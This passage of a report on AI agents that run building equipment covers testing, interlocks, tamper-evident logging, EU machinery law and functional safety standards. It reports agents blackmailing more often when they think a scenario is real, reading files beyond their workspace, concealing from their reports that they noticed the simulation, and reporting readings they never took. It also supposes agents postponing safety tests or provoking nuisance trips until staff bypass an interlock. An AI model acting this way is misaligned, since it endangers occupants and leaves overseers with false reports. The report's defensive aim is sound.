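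The trials must also resemble real use, which is harder to achieve. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 17% of all runs, less than a third of its rate in the runs it described as real. A buyer who relied on the overall rate could therefore badly underestimate the danger, and more runs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

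Realistic simulations are difficult to build. Habdank's early agents noticed that sensors read zero on the first shift, that the clock did not advance between readings and that the crew had placeholder names. One agent read files outside its workspace, found the attack labelled as test material and refused it. After Habdank fixed these faults, only three of the reports agents wrote in 672 episodes contained the word "simulation" or a close variant. Grok 4.7 still used such words in its recorded reasoning in most of its episodes, so a tester who read only the reports would have thought the problem was solved.

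An attacker also chooses the messages most likely to work. Habdank tried nine versions of the attack scripts and kept those that worked best, so an average rate over 3,000 messages is weak evidence about an attack aimed at this building.

An owner can trust the boiler's cut-out without tripping it 3,000 times because its failure rate can be estimated from records of many similar parts, which wear out in much the same way in different boilers. One successful trip wouldn't establish that rate. No such records exist for a new model version in a building where an outsider may be sending it messages. Tests can help an owner choose between models, but they can't replace the cut-out.

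### How a good installation decays

The calculations for the boiler's cut-out assume a yearly test. If the caretaker skips one, the average probability of failure on demand over those two years doubles to 0.0175, and the cut-out drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The agent should not keep the calendar for these tests, because it could postpone one by moving an appointment.

Nuisance trips, in which an interlock acts when there is no danger, tempt people to bypass it. Suppose a faulty temperature switch makes the cut-out leave the care home cold four times in one winter. After the fourth time, somebody will want to wire around it. If the bypass stays in place for a month, the boiler has no cut-out for 8% of the year. An agent could also trip an interlock repeatedly until the staff wanted to bypass it.

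The owner should treat every nuisance trip as a fault to repair. A separate thermometer beside the switch would let the caretaker see whether the boiler was really too hot. If it wasn't, a technician can replace the switch or fit three switches that shut the boiler down only when at least two of them trip. Raising the trip temperature is quicker, but it reduces the safety margin, and whoever approves it should first rule out the agent as the cause of the trips.

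Changes to the agent need as much attention as changes to the boiler, because a new model can use the same permissions differently. Habdank raised the limit on tool calls from 12 to 32 per shift for the newer models because GPT-6 kept reaching the old limit in its first runs. The owner's contract should therefore prevent the vendor from changing the model or its tools without notice, and the owner should decide in advance which tests each change requires.

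| Change | What it could undo | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new model may find a path that the old one missed | Hostile test |
| New tool, account or source of messages | A path to an actuator or a person that nobody has examined | Path tracing, then the hostile test |
| More servers or a larger boiler | The limits in the checker and the interlock's response time | Calculations, then the trip test |
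| Update to the building management system | Permissions and default settings | Path tracing, a day without the agent |
| Fewer night staff, or a new use for a room | The manual fallback | A drill at night |

With monthly model updates, the company with 500 buildings would need 6,000 hostile tests a year if it tested every building separately. If the buildings share one design, it can test each version once on one set of isolated equipment, for a total of 12 tests a year. It still has to run the trip tests in every building, because testing one building won't reveal a stuck valve in another.

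If the care home trains its night staff only when the agent arrives and 30% of them leave each year, 34% of the trained staff remain after three years. The owner should train new staff before their first night alone, and record who took part in each drill and how long it took.

None of this works without reliable records. In Habdank's study, some agents reported readings they had never taken. In three episodes, an agent described a failed second reading of the communications link, but the record of its tool calls showed no such reading. The command checker, controllers and interlocks should therefore write their own logs, including every command the checker refused, to a recorder that the agent can't change.

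One common way to detect changes to the log is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, its code and all the later ones no longer match. An intruder with full control of the recorder could recalculate them all, so the recorder should print the latest code on paper every day. A person should also read the refused commands each week without relying on the agent's summary.

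### What European law requires

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives 20 January 2027 as the date when Europe's new machinery regulation replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation sets safety requirements that a product must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service, so it applies more directly to a robot than to the way an owner later connects an agent. An owner who adds an agent to an existing machine should still ask whether this counts as a substantial modification, because whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties.

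Several requirements in the European Union's regulation fit agents well. Connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, must not cause a hazardous situation. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, and losing the network must not cause danger. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep records of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years.

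The regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". That covers an outsider who hijacks the agent, but an agent that pursues its own goal is not obviously a third party, since the owner installed it. A stricter rule applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, whatever the reason. But a language model that no longer learns after its release might not count as self-evolving. The regulation concerns hazards from machinery, so an agent that left bedrooms cold without making the boiler dangerous would probably not break it.

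A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that need assessment by an outside body. Two of them involve self-evolving machine learning that performs a safety function. Manufacturers can avoid both categories by keeping AI out of their safety functions, which gives them a commercial reason for separation.

IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* says manufacturers' associations asked to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, when a separate EU law on the security of digital products takes full effect. They estimated that compliance would cost more than €1 million for each platform architecture. Trade unions replied that the dangers of remote access were not new. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that in April 2026 the Commission foresaw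 no delay. The supporting standard, EN 50742, was due in October, only three months before the deadline. A manufacturer that can't fully apply such a standard may need an outside assessment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

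The amended AI Act also narrows the term "safety component". It excludes AI that only improves performance, automation or convenience and has no bearing on safety, but still covers AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't avoid the classification simply by calling a heating agent an optimisation tool. In the first draft of the laboratory's design, a failure of the agent could have trapped a technician in gas. In the final design, the handle, the hand valve and the default settings prevent that, so the agent is much less likely to be a safety component.

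Even then, the high-risk rules for machinery apply only if the machine belongs to a category that may need outside assessment. Relatively few machines are expected to qualify at present, according to a British government memorandum included in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) for Northern Ireland. Most owners of agent-controlled equipment therefore probably can't rely on the high-risk rules to ensure that their equipment is checked.

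### What the standards cover

Functional safety standards are slowly starting to address AI. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) offers guidance on AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions, as in the robot prototype by Huang and colleagues. An interlock around a building agent is a conventional safety function.

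A successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The specification's part on examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, as the ISO/IEC schedule shows. The British standards body BSI describes TS 22440's treatment of security threats as "general considerations".

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still the one on sale. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The new edition clarifies how its scope applies to AI, and its part on hardware adds requirements on common-cause failures, which would help a reviewer object to two channels sharing one password. But IEC says that outside the hazard and risk analysis, the series sets no requirements for malicious acts arising from a security risk. It refers engineers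 to the IEC 62443 security standards instead.

This gap is deliberate. When the committee draft appeared, a member of the standards community warned in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list discussion, that many people would be unhappy that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out". In the same message, the writer described strong disagreement over how to evaluate safety-critical software statistically. An approver told that 3,000 clean trials have proved an agent safe should know that specialists haven't agreed on such claims even for ordinary software.

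| Law or standard | Status in early December 2026 | Attack by an outsider | Agent acting against its operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Covered | Not named, though some limits apply whatever the motive |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Covered | Not named; "unpredictable model behaviour" is the closest risk |
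| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024, guidance only | Not in its published summary | Not in its published summary |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | General considerations | Not in its published scope |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote closed in November, publication expected in early 2027 | Hazard and risk analysis only | Not in its published scope |

A certificate also covers only what the manufacturer submitted. An installer can still connect the power supply of a SIL 2 certified safety relay to a circuit breaker that the agent controls. The approver should ask for the certificates but still insist on all four tests.

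The hazard and risk analysis under IEC 61508 already has to consider malicious acts. Even before the standards name hostile agents, an owner can use the contract to require analysts to treat the agent as a possible source of such acts and to assume it has the access and knowledge it will have in the building.
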